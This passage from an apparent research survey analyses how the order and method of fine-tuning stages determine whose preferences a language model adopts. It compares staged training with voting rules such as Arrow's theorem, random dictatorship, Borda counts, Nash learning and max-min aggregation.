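*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes the strongest general claim for early training. It argues that models are elastic, meaning that fine-tuning moves them away from what they learned in pretraining and further training lets them return to it.

In their first experiment, they saved three successive checkpoints during SFT and collected responses from each. They then trained earlier checkpoints on responses from later ones, and later checkpoints on responses from earlier ones. The second direction gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. Some of the differences were large, such as 0.159 against 0.202, and others negligible, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also used different text, so a lower loss might mean only that the earlier checkpoint's responses were easier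 to predict.

The second experiment trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of desirable behaviour, such as safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on a larger number of desirable examples started out better but deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

This result supports the importance of pretraining, but it also shows that a few hundred examples in a final stage can undo the effect of thousands in the stage before it. If three groups' preferences entered the model in this way, the middle group would lose, and the last group would win easily because its data moved the model back towards what it had learned first. Going last would help a group much less if its views were rare in the pretraining data.

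Ji and colleagues also prove that adding a small dataset disturbs the model's fit to each of the other datasets in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If one dataset is a thousand times larger than another, the model's fit to the larger one worsens about a thousandth as much. But the theorem describes a model fitted to all the datasets together, so it concerns dataset size, not training order. Pretraining data is both larger and earlier, and most evidence that pretraining's effects persist doesn't separate these two advantages.

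### When to introduce new data

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (Baek, Maini and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of timing more directly. It uses three specialised collections, of music notation, chemistry and mathematical proofs, each with about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Such data is usually saved for fine-tuning. The paper compares this approach with also mixing the data into pretraining, as up to 5% of the total, before fine-tuning on it. For music, early mixing achieved the same performance with 1.75 times less pretraining. Early mixing also reduced the loss of general knowledge during fine-tuning.

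With only 30 million tokens of music data, adding the data in the last tenth of pretraining worked better than including it from the start, because the model that saw it from the start repeated it so often that it overfitted. The experiment also compares early and late exposure with late exposure alone, so it does not test the effect of swapping the order of the training data. Knowledge of chemistry does not conflict with general web text in the way that two groups' preferences can conflict with each other.

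In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and began adding safety data (refusals and rewritten harmful text) after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. With ordinary sampling, models that began receiving this data at 20% or 60% were generally the safest. After further fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems, starting at about 20% worked best. Starting at 0% was best only with a decoding method that discards continuations the model associates with harmful content.

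Starting earlier also meant using more safety data in total, so timing and quantity varied together. But quantity alone can't explain the results, because the models with the most safety data weren't always the safest. Tice and colleagues likewise got most of the benefit of their synthetic documents by adding them only in the final 10% of base training. These results favour introducing important data before post-training, but not putting it first.

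### A record of recency is not a preference for recent data

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) showed in *Fresh in Memory* that a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, contain information about when it learned something. This finding might also seem to support the last-group advantage. The researchers fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on six datasets, one after another. The datasets contained facts about 16,000 famous people, whose names were replaced with random strings so that the model couldn't rely on pretraining.

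They then trained a simple classifier on the activations. It could tell names in the first dataset from names in the sixth more than 90% of the time, including names the classifier itself had not seen. Training the model again on one of the earlier datasets moved that dataset to the recent end of the scale. After 30 further passes through all six datasets mixed together, the classifier was still right about 63% of the time, against 50% by chance.

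None of this shows that the model favours recent data. Each dataset described different people, so old and new answers never conflicted. A classifier can read the training order from the activations, but the model might use that information to favour recent data, to favour older data, or not at all. To test this, researchers could train a model on contradictory facts or preferences at different stages, see which ones it followed, and then alter the training-order signal in the activations to see whether its choice changed.

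### What decides between early and late

For a preference stage that uses the latest model as its reference, one inequality covers much of the evidence. Let L be the lead, in log-odds, that the model already gives to one response over another. Let g be the later group's score gap in the opposite direction, and a the fraction of that gap that the stage covers before it stops. The later group overturns the earlier preference when

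a × g > L

Suppose that after SFT the model chooses a neutral answer over a partisan one 90% of the time, a lead of 2.20 in log-odds. If 60% of a later group prefers the partisan answer and β is 1, the score gap is 0.41, and exact training lowers the neutral share only to 86%. If 95% of the group prefers the partisan answer, the gap is 2.94 and the neutral share falls to 32%.

Conflict between the datasets determines whether g is positive. Most UltraFeedback labels barely distinguished the stances, so g was close to zero and the earlier stances survived. g is larger when the later group agrees more strongly or β is lower. With β at 0.1, the same 60–40 group has a gap of 4.05, which reduces the neutral share to 14% if training is exact. The number of steps and the learning rate determine a. In this example, the neutral answer stays ahead if the stage stops before covering about 54% of the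 distance.

The inequality treats each pair of responses separately, but real networks use the same weights for all of them, so late training can dominate even when nothing in the data conflicts. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a tiny model with 2 million parameters on four tasks in turn, including adding numbers and sorting digits. The tasks had different prompts and no contradictory answers, yet learning each new task destroyed the model's accuracy on the earlier ones.

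Learning rate also affects how much a model forgets. Marek and colleagues pretrained small models on English to the same level, then trained them on Spanish until they reached the same level there. Models trained on Spanish with a lower learning rate forgot less English. Two developers could therefore satisfy a later group equally well but preserve different amounts of an earlier group's influence. Spare capacity also reduced forgetting, because small models that had already learned from a great deal of text had to forget more of it to learn something new.

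The training method also affects how much influence a stage has. At the exact optimum of SFT, the model reproduces the answers in the dataset at the frequencies found there, whatever it did before. DPO with a moving reference adjusts the model's existing odds. Part of SFT's strength in *Value Drifts* may therefore come from the method rather than its early position, and SFT might have even more influence if it came last. This fits the bias towards SFT that Fernando and colleagues found when they placed it after DPO. On questions its examples cover, a group that writes answers can set the model's odds regardless of earlier training, which a group that compares answers can't do because its comparisons only multiply the existing odds.

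## Which voting rule a training order resembles

A staged training run combines several groups' preferences into one ranking of responses, much as a voting procedure combines ballots, so the standard tests for voting procedures apply to it. The last-only rule treats groups as unequally as possible but gives them little reason to lie about what they want, while the sum rule treats them equally but gives them a reason to lie.

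### Three rules and six tests

Suppose m groups take part. Let F(y) be the amount that the whole sequence adds to the log-probability of response y, leaving aside a constant that is the same for every response. All three rules are weighted sums of the groups' scores:

F(y) = w₁f₁(y) + w₂f₂(y) + … + w_m f_m(y)

Under the sum rule, every weight is 1. Under the last-only rule, the last group has a weight of 1 and the others have 0. Under the decay rule, the last group has a weight of 1, the group before it has c, the group before that has c², and so on, for some c between 0 and 1. We assume that the original model gives every response the same probability, and that all groups train with the same β and for the same number of steps.

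Anonymity requires the result to stay the same when groups swap preferences with each other. Unanimity requires the model to rank A above B whenever every group does. A group is a dictator if the model ranks A above B whenever that group does, whatever the others prefer. Non-dictatorship requires that no group be a dictator. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the ranking of A and B to depend only on how each group ranks those two. The table also covers whether larger groups have more influence and whether a group can gain by submitting false labels.

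| Test | Sum rule | Last-only rule | Decay rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Passes: all weights are equal | Fails: replacing the last group's preferences changes the result | Fails: two groups that swap places also swap weights |
| Unanimity | Passes: positive gaps add up to a positive gap | Passes: the last group shares the unanimous view | Passes: a positive gap stays positive when it shrinks |
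| Non-dictatorship | Passes: other groups can outweigh any group if their scores are large enough | Fails: the last group always gets its way | Passes, but only because earlier groups may have larger scores |
| Independence | Fails: the sizes of the gaps matter, not just their directions | Passes: the last group's ranking of A and B settles the pair | Fails: the sizes of the gaps matter |
| Group size | No effect: each stage counts once | No effect: only position counts | No effect, unless larger groups train for more steps |
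| Misreporting | Vulnerable: larger scores bring more influence | Resistant: the last group gets its favourite by being honest, and no other group has any influence | Vulnerable: earlier groups just have to exaggerate more |

The decay rule only narrowly avoids being a dictatorship. Suppose all groups feel equally strongly about A and B, so that each has a gap of 1 in either direction. The sum rule is then a majority vote among groups. Under the decay rule with c = 0.8, the two groups before the last can together outvote it, because 0.8 + 0.64 is more than 1. With c = 0.6, it takes three groups. With c = ½, no number of earlier groups is enough, because the sum ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + ... never reaches 1. Half-finished stages with a fixed reference have exactly this factor, so the last group would win every such disagreement.

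Group size has no direct effect under any of the rules, but a developer could let it count by giving a large group several stages. Meyer's *On the semantics of merging*, a study of ways to combine conflicting sources of information, describes a majority property, which means that the result agrees with a source if that source appears often enough. The sum rule has this property. Under the decay rule, the extra stages help only if they come late. With c at ½, a hundred stages for one group at the start of training can't outweigh a single final stage for another group with an equal and opposite gap.

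### Arrow's theorem

None of the three rules passes all of the first four tests, and no procedure that uses only rankings could. Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no such procedure can accept every possible combination of rankings, always return a consistent ranking, and satisfy unanimity, non-dictatorship and independence. The last-only rule meets every condition except non-dictatorship.

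A voter can be a dictator in this sense without having any views to impose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) describes a committee of three that votes by majority, where one member always copies whoever sits nearest. The copier is always on the winning side and so counts as a dictator. Similarly, if the last dataset came from a representative sample of all users, the last group would still be a dictator under the last-only rule, but its preferences would already be a compromise among everyone's. The rule is much harder to defend when the last dataset comes from a single country or a single contractor's staff.

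The sum and decay rules avoid Arrow's result by using the sizes of the score gaps, not only the rankings. In the running example, each group scores C at 1.5, so C wins with a total of 3, against 2 each for A and B. If both groups scored C at 0.2 instead, C would fall from first place to last, although neither group's ranking would change. This violates Arrow's independence condition, which requires the final order of A and C to depend only on how each group ranks A against C. The sum rule does satisfy a version of the condition that uses gap sizes, because the final gap between A and C depends only on each group's gap between them.

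Blackorby and Bossert (2004) argue in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that using richer information than rankings is the most promising way around Arrow's theorem. But the economist Amartya Sen showed that numerical strengths of preference aren't enough unless they are also comparable between people. Preference training adds them up as if they were comparable, though no one has checked that they are. A large score gap shows agreement among a group's members rather than how deeply they care.

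The table takes each group's scores as given, but independence can already fail when the members' preferences are combined into those scores. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with three voters and the Borda count. One voter ranks four options A, B, C, D, and the other two rank them B, A, C, D, so B wins by 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom, A wins by 10 points to 9, although all three still rank A and B in the same order as before. A group's IPO scores behave the same way if its members compare every pair equally often. If these three voters were the last group, the last-only rule would pass the change into the model, and the first voter, who prefers A, would have gained by misreporting their ranking.

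### Drawing the last place by lot

The last-only rule resists misreporting between groups because it is a dictatorship. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong, 2015) summarises the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem as showing that dictatorships are the only non-random procedures that never reward misreporting and never choose an option when everyone prefers another. The theorem applies to choices among three or more options.

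A developer could make the last-only rule fairer by drawing the last group at random, which would make the procedure a random dictatorship. Every group would have the same chance of deciding the result, so the procedure would satisfy anonymity before the draw, and each group would still do best by labeling honestly. When no voter is indifferent between any two options, random dictatorship is the only procedure that treats voters equally, gives them no reason to misreport their preferences, and never selects an option that everyone likes less than another.

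The draw should come after the groups have submitted their data. A group that already knew it wouldn't be last would have no reason to label carefully, though it would have no reason to lie either. The developer would also have to decide whether to treat groups or people equally. In the running example, treating groups equally gives the minority a 50% chance of going last, while drawing one person at random and putting that person's group last gives it a 20% chance.

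Giving both groups an equal chance in the draw doesn't help the group that loses. Suppose the model always gives its most probable response, and measure each group's satisfaction by the score that group gives the response. An equal draw produces either A or B, which one group scores 2 and the other 0, so each group's expected score is 1. Both groups would give the compromise, C, 1.5, but a random dictatorship never produces C here because it is neither group's favourite. This doesn't count as a loss under the usual definition of efficiency, which depends only on rankings and not on how close C is to each group's favourite.

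Ties create a further problem, because if the group that wins the draw has no preference between several responses, someone else has to choose among them. The usual solution, random serial dictatorship, puts the voters in a random order, and each in turn narrows the remaining options to their favourites. This rule still resists misreporting, but Brandl and colleagues give a case with four voters and four options where it chooses the options with probabilities of 5/12, 5/12, 1/12 and 1/12, even though all four voters would prefer an even lottery between the first two. With at least four voters and four options, no extension of random dictatorship that treats all voters alike and all options alike can both avoid this kind of loss and resist misreporting.

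*Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (2024) points out that the conflict depends on the standard of efficiency. Random serial dictatorship meets the weaker standard of never choosing an option when another is better for someone and worse for nobody. Preference datasets cover so few of the possible responses that something like a tie would be common. A developer who chooses the last group in the order at random should therefore probably choose the whole order at random.

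### Exaggeration and competition for later places

Under the sum rule, a group gains influence as its scores rise, and it can raise them by exaggerating its preferences when labelling. In the running example, the majority could report scores of 4 for A and 0 for both B and C. It would choose A 98% of the time over both B (instead of 88%) and C (instead of 62%), and split its choices evenly between B and C. A would then win with a total of 4. The minority could do the same for B.

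The table shows each group's true score for the winning response, with the majority's score first. A coin toss decides ties between A and B.

| | Minority honest | Minority exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| Majority honest | 1.5, 1.5 | 0, 2 |
| Majority exaggerates | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each group does better by exaggerating, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had both been honest. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the compromise response, C, loses because each group gains by pretending to dislike it. Exaggerating all scores in proportion would do less harm. If both groups doubled their true scores, for example, C would still win.

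IPO limits exaggeration because its scores are bounded, but a group can still exaggerate a lot. A group that splits 60–40 between two responses has a score gap of 0.1 at a penalty setting of 1. If it labelled unanimously instead, the gap would rise to 0.5 and the group would have five times as much influence. With DPO, the gap has no finite limit under unanimous labels, so it would keep growing until training stopped.

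Under the decay rule, a group can make up for an early position by exaggerating its preferences. With c at ½, the first of four groups has an eighth of the last group's weight, and it could compensate by reporting gaps eight times as large. It could also lobby to go last, which would raise its weight eightfold. Under the last-only rule, only the last group has any influence, and under the sum rule, position makes no difference. A group that doesn't know which rule its developer's settings produce could therefore lobby for a position that gives it no advantage.

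Even under the decay rule, moving later isn't always an advantage, because a group might displace an ally. Suppose two groups prefer A to B, one by 1 and the other by 3, while a third group prefers B by 1.5 and goes last. With c at ½, if the weaker supporter of A goes first and the stronger one second, A wins by 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 − 1.5 = 0.25. If the two supporters swap places, the weaker one goes later, but B wins by 0.25.

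The last-only rule's resistance to misreporting also depends on the model always giving its most probable response. If the model samples from its probabilities instead, an honest majority that goes last gets A only 57% of the time. It could raise that figure by labelling unanimously for A. The other group has no influence, so this exaggeration would serve only to overcome the penalty for moving away from the original model.

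### When the last group leaves something open

Earlier groups have no influence under the pure last-only rule, but with shared weights they keep some influence over whatever the last group's data leave undetermined. The result is closer to a lexicographic rule, named after the way dictionaries order words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. The last group's preferences come first, the previous group's preferences break any ties, and so on back to the first group.

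This is still a dictatorship in Arrow's sense, because his definition covers only the dictator's strict preferences. Other people may decide between options the dictator ranks equally, which could matter a great deal to earlier groups. If the last group cares only about medical questions, an earlier group could still determine how the model talks about religion.

Philosophers and computer scientists have studied the same structure in the logic of belief change, which concerns how a reasoner should update beliefs when new information conflicts with them. Abhaya Nayak proposed lexicographic revision. As *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) defines it, a reasoner who learns a new statement treats every situation where the statement is true as more plausible than every situation where it is false. The order within each of these two groups stays the same.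 After several revisions, as *Representing states in iterated belief revision* (2023) explains, the latest statement makes the broadest division and earlier statements refine it.

Nayak also merged two whole rankings in this way, using one to refine the other, and Meyer generalised the method to any number of rankings. The sources are ordered from most to least reliable, and a less reliable source matters only where all the more reliable ones are indifferent. The method applies to a training order read backwards, with the last group as the most reliable source.

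Suppose the majority ranks A first, C second and B third, while the minority likes B and C equally and puts A last. If the minority goes last, its ranking puts A at the bottom, the majority's ranking breaks the tie between B and C, and the final order is C, B, A. If the majority goes last, the final order is A, C, B, and the minority's ranking has no effect. Meyer also considers the sum rule, which adds up the ranks that the sources give each option. If the best rank counts as 0, A and C tie with a total of 1 each, whichever group goes last.

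The comparison between training and lexicographic merging fails when the last group is evenly divided. In Meyer's version, if a source ranks two options equally, the next source's ranking decides between them. But if half of a group's labels favour B and half favour C, exact training with a fixed reference sets the score gap between B and C to zero, which erases any preference an earlier group had created. To leave a question to earlier groups, the last group would therefore have to omit it from its dataset, along with any related questions that the model might generalise from.

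The belief-change literature also assumes that sources are ranked by reliability, as in Meyer's list. A training order doesn't establish such a ranking, since a dataset can come last simply because it arrived last.

### How legislatures order their votes

Legislatures are a well-studied case in which order affects a collective decision. Under the successive procedure, which many European parliaments use, members consider the options one at a time. They accept an option if a majority prefers it to everything still to come, and otherwise reject it and move on. Bredereck, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Parliamentary Voting Procedures*, point out that an option that beats every other head to head is certain to win only if it comes last or second to last. This assumes sincere voters, who follow their true preferences without trying to anticipate later votes.

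One of their examples, relabelled here to match the running example, has three voters:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | B | A |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | A | C | B |

C beats both A and B by two votes to one. But if the members vote on C first, they reject it, because only voter 1 prefers it to both of the others. B then beats A by two votes to one and wins. If C comes second or third, it wins. The compromise does worse in an early vote because people who like it second best still hope for their favourite.

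Voter 3 could prevent this by looking ahead. Rejecting C leads to B, which voter 3 likes least, so voter 3 would do better to vote for C at once, forming a majority with voter 1. The amendment procedure, which the US Congress and the British parliament use, solves the problem without foresight. It pits two options against each other and then pits the winner against the next option, so C wins in every order. Yang (2025), in *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners*, notes more generally that any option that can win under the amendment procedure with some agenda can also win under the successive procedure with some agenda.

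Staged training differs from a parliamentary agenda because it orders the voters rather than the options. In a parliament, every member votes at every step, and the agenda determines which options they vote on. In staged training, only one group votes at each stage, and the responses it can compare don't depend on what earlier groups chose. We therefore can't use the last-two-places result to infer which group benefits from going late.

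If the three voters above were groups that scored their first, second and third choices 2, 1 and 0, the sum rule would put C first in every order. The last-only rule would put C first only if voter 1 went last. If voter 3 went last, it would choose A, which loses to both other options head to head. If voters were sincere, neither parliamentary procedure could choose A under any agenda.

### The last proposer

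A closer parallel is a legislature whose members take turns making proposals. *The Power of the Last Word in Legislative Policy Making* (Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo, 2004) models one where each proposal faces an immediate majority vote against the current policy and replaces it if it passes. Here the order applies to the people making proposals, and the last of them can have enormous power.

In the main case, each member has a project that benefits that member alone and costs everyone something. Under fairly weak conditions, only the last proposer's project survives, rather than a package of projects that suits a majority. These conditions include having enough different members make proposals, so giving more people a turn doesn't necessarily spread power. But if one policy would beat every other in a head-to-head vote, it wins whenever a majority of members get to propose, and the last proposer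 has no special advantage.

Training with a fixed reference has no such protection, because the last group needs nobody's approval, unlike the last proposer, who needs a majority of votes. A response that most groups prefer to every other can lose if the last group dislikes it.

The similar vocabulary can also mislead. In the legislature, power concentrates in the last proposer when the current policy changes from round to round. A moving reference in training sounds similar but protects earlier groups. A training stage with a fixed reference replaces what came before, as a successful proposal does.

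### What the person who sets the schedule can achieve

A legislature's agenda setter can sometimes lead voters to a result that all of them dislike. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, give an example with four policies, w, x, y and z, and three voters:

| Voter | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | z, w, x, y |
| 2 | x, y, z, w |
| 3 | y, z, w, x |

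The current policy is z, and the agenda setter wants w. The setter proposes y, which beats z by two votes to one, then x, which beats y, and then w, which beats x. If voters consider each vote separately, all three proposals pass, and the group ends up with w even though every voter prefers z.

A person who sets a training schedule can't do this under any of the three rules, because they all satisfy unanimity. If every group scores z above w, so does the final model, regardless of training order. Shepsle and Weingast showed in 1984 that voters who look ahead limit a setter who must announce the full agenda in advance. In this example, the best that setter can get is x. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues found that a setter who can choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote gets w again, even when voters look ahead.

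The scheduler's power depends on the training conditions. Under the sum rule, changing the order does not affect the result. Under the last-only rule, the scheduler can select any one group's ranking but cannot produce any other, so ten groups can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways with at most ten different results. In the running example, the scheduler can make either A or B the most likely response, but never C.

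Under the decay rule, the same scheduler's power depends on c. If the minority goes last, B has a score of 2 and C has 1.5 + 1.5c, so C wins when c is above ⅓. The same calculation applies to A if the majority goes last, so the compromise wins in either order when c is above ⅓. When c is lower, the scheduler can choose between the two groups' favourites.

Agenda control in parliaments seems to be harder than these examples suggest. When Bredereck and colleagues tested it on real voting data, it rarely succeeded. A developer who trains to completion with a fixed reference doesn't have this difficulty, because the model follows the ranking of whichever group comes last, and the developer can choose that group without realizing that the choice matters.

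Besides order, a scheduler controls how many stages each group gets and whether a group is included at all. With a moving reference, repeating a group's stage multiplies its scores. If the majority had four stages and the minority one, A would score 8, C 7.5 and B 2, so the majority's favourite would replace the compromise. Leaving a group out resembles what Yang calls control by deleting voters, such as persuading members of a parliament to abstain. Even an anonymous rule can be open to this, because anonymity concerns only how the rule treats the groups that take part.

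A result from Tamine and colleagues reduces the number of training runs this kind of control requires. When the groups' contributions add up exactly, a developer can train one model on each group's data and then calculate how a model trained on any combination of groups would rank a given set of responses. Tamine and colleagues use this to estimate how much each data source contributes to a model. A developer with 20 groups could use it to compare more than a million combinations after 20 training runs, then train on whichever combination gave the ranking the developer preferred.

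## Explicit aggregation rules applied to the same disagreement

A developer can choose an aggregation rule openly instead of leaving the result to the training schedule. The many rules researchers have proposed give different results in the running example. Of the six rules compared first, three choose A, the majority's favourite, and one chooses C, the compromise. The other two choose at random, with A the most likely result. None reliably chooses B, the result of staged training when the minority goes last and the reference is fixed.

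### Three rules that choose the majority's favourite

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooled training ranks responses much as a Borda count would. A response's Borda score is its chance of beating a response drawn at random from the comparison data. Halpern and colleagues state the precise theorem, which is that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses exactly by Borda score if each response can have its own reward and the loss has a finite minimum.

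The proof takes one step. At the minimum, changing r(y) slightly can't lower the loss, so its derivative is zero, which gives

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y preferred to z)

The left side is the win rate that the fitted rewards predict for y, and the right side is y's Borda score. The predicted win rate is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score has a higher reward.

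In the running example, A beats B 73% of the time and beats C 53% of the time, so its win rates add up to 1.26. This puts A narrowly ahead of C, with 1.20, and well ahead of B, with 0.54.

A size-weighted utilitarian rule averages the scores over all the people. A gets 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, C gets 1.5 and B gets 0.4, so A wins again. But comparisons don't reveal how strongly people feel. If everyone prefers one response by 1.39 points, it wins 80% of comparisons. It also wins 80% if 84% of people prefer it by 3 points and 16% prefer the other response by 20, even though the other response then has the higher average score. Halpern and colleagues point out that no method can distinguish such populations using win rates alone.

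Nash learning from human feedback uses a game instead of rewards. Two policies each produce a response, people choose between them, and the solution is the policy with the best worst-case win rate. For a single prompt, social choice theorists call this solution a maximal lottery. In the example, A wins both of its head-to-head contests, so the solution is always to answer A.

Nash learning is most useful when majorities form a cycle. Suppose three equal groups rank the responses A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. No response beats both of the others, and Nash learning gives each a probability of one third.

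All three rules would choose C if the majority were a little smaller. The utilitarian rule switches to C when the majority falls below 75% of the people, pooled training below 74% and Nash learning below 72%. The minority's views count under these rules, but at 80–20 they aren't quite enough to change the choice.

Nash learning has the best worst-case guarantee of the methods that use anonymous comparisons. Halpern and colleagues report a result by Gölz and colleagues on distortion, which is the best achievable average reward divided by the average reward a method delivers. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and η measures how sharply people's choices respond to differences in reward. When η is large, Nash learning's distortion is at most about η/2, and no method that gets one comparison from each person can do better in the worst case. Choosing the response with the highest Borda score can have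 a distortion of about η or more. In the running example η would be 2, which is too small to conclude much from these limits.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object that both methods let a bare majority determine the output entirely. If 51% of people prefer one of two responses, Nash learning always gives that response, and so does RLHF without a penalty for leaving the reference policy. The penalty reduces this effect a good deal. If the reference policy gives both responses equally often, pooled DPO gives the more popular one 51% of the time when β is 1 and 60% when β is 0.1. But when β is 0.1 and people are divided 80–20, it gives the more popular response almost every time, so the objection holds for many real training runs.

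### Protecting the worse-off group

A max-min rule chooses the response whose lowest score from any group is highest, regardless of group size. One group scores A at 0 and the other scores B at 0, while both score C at 1.5, so C wins.

The rule protects small groups, but it can also give them a great deal of power. Suppose one person in a thousand forms a third group that scores A and B at 1 and C at 0. The rule now chooses a coin toss between A and B, which gives everyone an expected score of 1, the highest possible for the worst-off group. C would have given each of the other 999 people 1.5.

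The developer also has to know which group each label came from. Kim and colleagues note that most methods of this kind assume explicit group labels, which developers often lack. The rule compares scores between groups, and careless labelling can distort that comparison.

### Dividing the outcome by lot or in proportion

Random dictatorship by person, which the previous section described, gives A 80% of the time, B 20% of the time and never C.

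Kim and colleagues wanted a proportional rule that needs only anonymous comparisons. Their method finds each response's lowest head-to-head win rate. The share of people who rank a response first can't exceed this rate, because anyone who ranks it first prefers it in every comparison. The method then gives each response a probability proportional to its lowest win rate.

The paper assumes that people always follow a fixed ranking. In the running example, this gives limits of 80% for A and 20% each for B and C. Dividing these by their total of 120% gives final probabilities of 67%, 17% and 17%. If people instead choose with the Bradley–Terry probabilities the example uses elsewhere, the limits are 53%, 27% and 47%, and the final probabilities are 42% for A, 21% for B and 37% for C. This second result is close to what pooled training gives with β at 1.

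With fixed rankings, C gets as much probability as B, although nobody ranks C first, because anonymous comparisons can't rule out a different population. The same win rates would arise if 60% of people ranked the responses A, C, B, 20% ranked them A, B, C, and 20% ranked them C, B, A, so that nobody ranked B first. A method that uses only the win rates can't give B 20% in one population and nothing in the other.

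Kim and colleagues also proved that a group with a share w of the people can't use manipulation to raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2, which is 60% for the minority here. The limit applies only to the favourite's probability, not to the group's expected score. If the minority pretended to rank A above C, the probability of its favourite, B, would rise from 17% to 20%. But C's probability would fall to zero, and the minority's expected score would fall from 0.58 to 0.40.

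Kim and colleagues proved that no rule can guarantee every group's favourite some proportional share and also always choose a response that beats all others head to head. They tested this trade-off on rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people. RLHF's choices beat a random film 78% of the time but left some people's favourites with no chance of being chosen. The proportional method's choices beat a random film 60% of the time, and it gave every favourite at least 49% of its proportional share. In tests with a 3-billion-parameter language model, the trade-off was clear on a synthetic dataset about colours and weaker on more ordinary prompts.

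The table sets the rules beside staged training. For the rules that don't randomise, it assumes that the model always gives its highest-ranked response.

| Method | Response | Majority's average score | Minority's average score | Needs to know who gave each label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley–Terry training | A | 2 | 0 | No |
| Size-weighted utilitarian | A | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| Nash learning | A | 2 | 0 | No |
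| Max-min | C | 1.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Random dictatorship by person | A 80%, B 20% | 1.6 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Population-proportional | A 42%, B 21%, C 37% | 1.39 | 0.98 | No |
| Stages, moving reference, either order | C | 1.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Stages, fixed reference, majority last | A | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| Stages, fixed reference, minority last | B | 0 | 2 | Yes |

With a moving reference, exact staged training ranks responses the same way as a utilitarian rule that weights every group equally. It matches max-min here only because the two groups' scores are symmetrical. If the majority scored A at 4 instead of 2, the utilitarian rule would choose A, but max-min would still choose C.

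### Near-duplicate responses

Borda scores depend on which responses people compare, and language models tend to produce many versions of the same answer. If the majority were 75% of the people instead of 80%, A's win rates would add up to 1.203 and C's to 1.195, so pooled training would still put A first. Adding a second religious reply almost identical to B would help C more than A, because C beats B slightly more often than A does. The totals would become 1.893 for A and 1.903 for C, so C would win even though nobody's preferences had changed.

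Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues that weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Near-duplicates then share a weight instead of each getting a full one. In the example, the two religious replies would split B's weight and A would lead again. The developer still has to decide how to measure closeness. A measure based on wording might separate two paraphrases of the same advice, or treat "you should" and "you shouldn't" as near-duplicates.

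Exact copies don't affect Nash learning, because A still beats everything else, but approximate copies can, however small the differences. Within each stage, staged training has the same weakness as pooled training, because when a group's members disagree, its scores come from the same kind of fit.

### When everyone agrees and the reward model doesn't

When each response can have its own reward, pooled Bradley–Terry training guarantees that if everyone prefers one response to another, the reward model will too. Real reward models, however, calculate rewards from shared features. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that the guarantee fails when rewards are weighted sums of fixed features, for a broad family of convex losses that includes the Bradley–Terry loss.

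This example adapts theirs. Four replies differ in length and warmth, both measured relative to reply 3. In the population, 80% value length and warmth equally, and 20% care only about keeping replies short.

| Reply | Length | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.01 | 0.015 |

Everyone prefers reply 4 to reply 3. Reply 4 is slightly shorter, which pleases the 20%, and for the 80% the extra warmth outweighs the lost length. But if people always follow their preferences and compare every pair equally often, the fitted reward is about 0.72 × length + 0.36 × warmth, which puts reply 4 slightly below reply 3. This happens because the large disagreements about replies 1 and 2 mostly determine the two weights, and ranking a nearly tied pair in the wrong order adds very little to the loss.

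Ge and colleagues also showed that these methods can miss a ranking that a majority supports on every pair. They designed an alternative that satisfies both conditions. It builds on Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. But their method searches over rankings instead of minimising a loss, so it doesn't fit easily into existing training code.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that a more flexible reward model doesn't solve the problem in general. Unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a small neural network with one hidden layer and bounded weights. Their counterexample for polynomials of degree d uses d(d+1) + 2 responses to one prompt, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. Datasets rarely compare that many responses to a prompt, so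 this particular failure may be uncommon in practice.

Another approach is to change the data instead of the model. If rewards are linear, comparisons are spread evenly over all directions in the feature space, and the compared responses are always the same distance apart, then unanimity holds under some further assumptions, but majority consistency can still fail. Samples from a language model are far from evenly spread, so the result is best read as a reason to study how developers select comparisons.

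Hollender and Kraiczy consider voters that are principles rather than people. Some developers train on judgments about a short list of principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The problem has practical relevance here because a few principles will often agree, whereas large groups of people seldom agree completely. A violation would give a higher reward to a less helpful and more toxic response.

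The same problem can arise in staged training. Hollender and Kraiczy give an example with a single voter in which limiting the size of the weights is enough to reverse one of that voter's preferences. A group whose members all agree could therefore lose a comparison in its own stage, before training on any other group begins. The sum rule's guarantee of unanimity in the previous section assumed that each response could have its own score.

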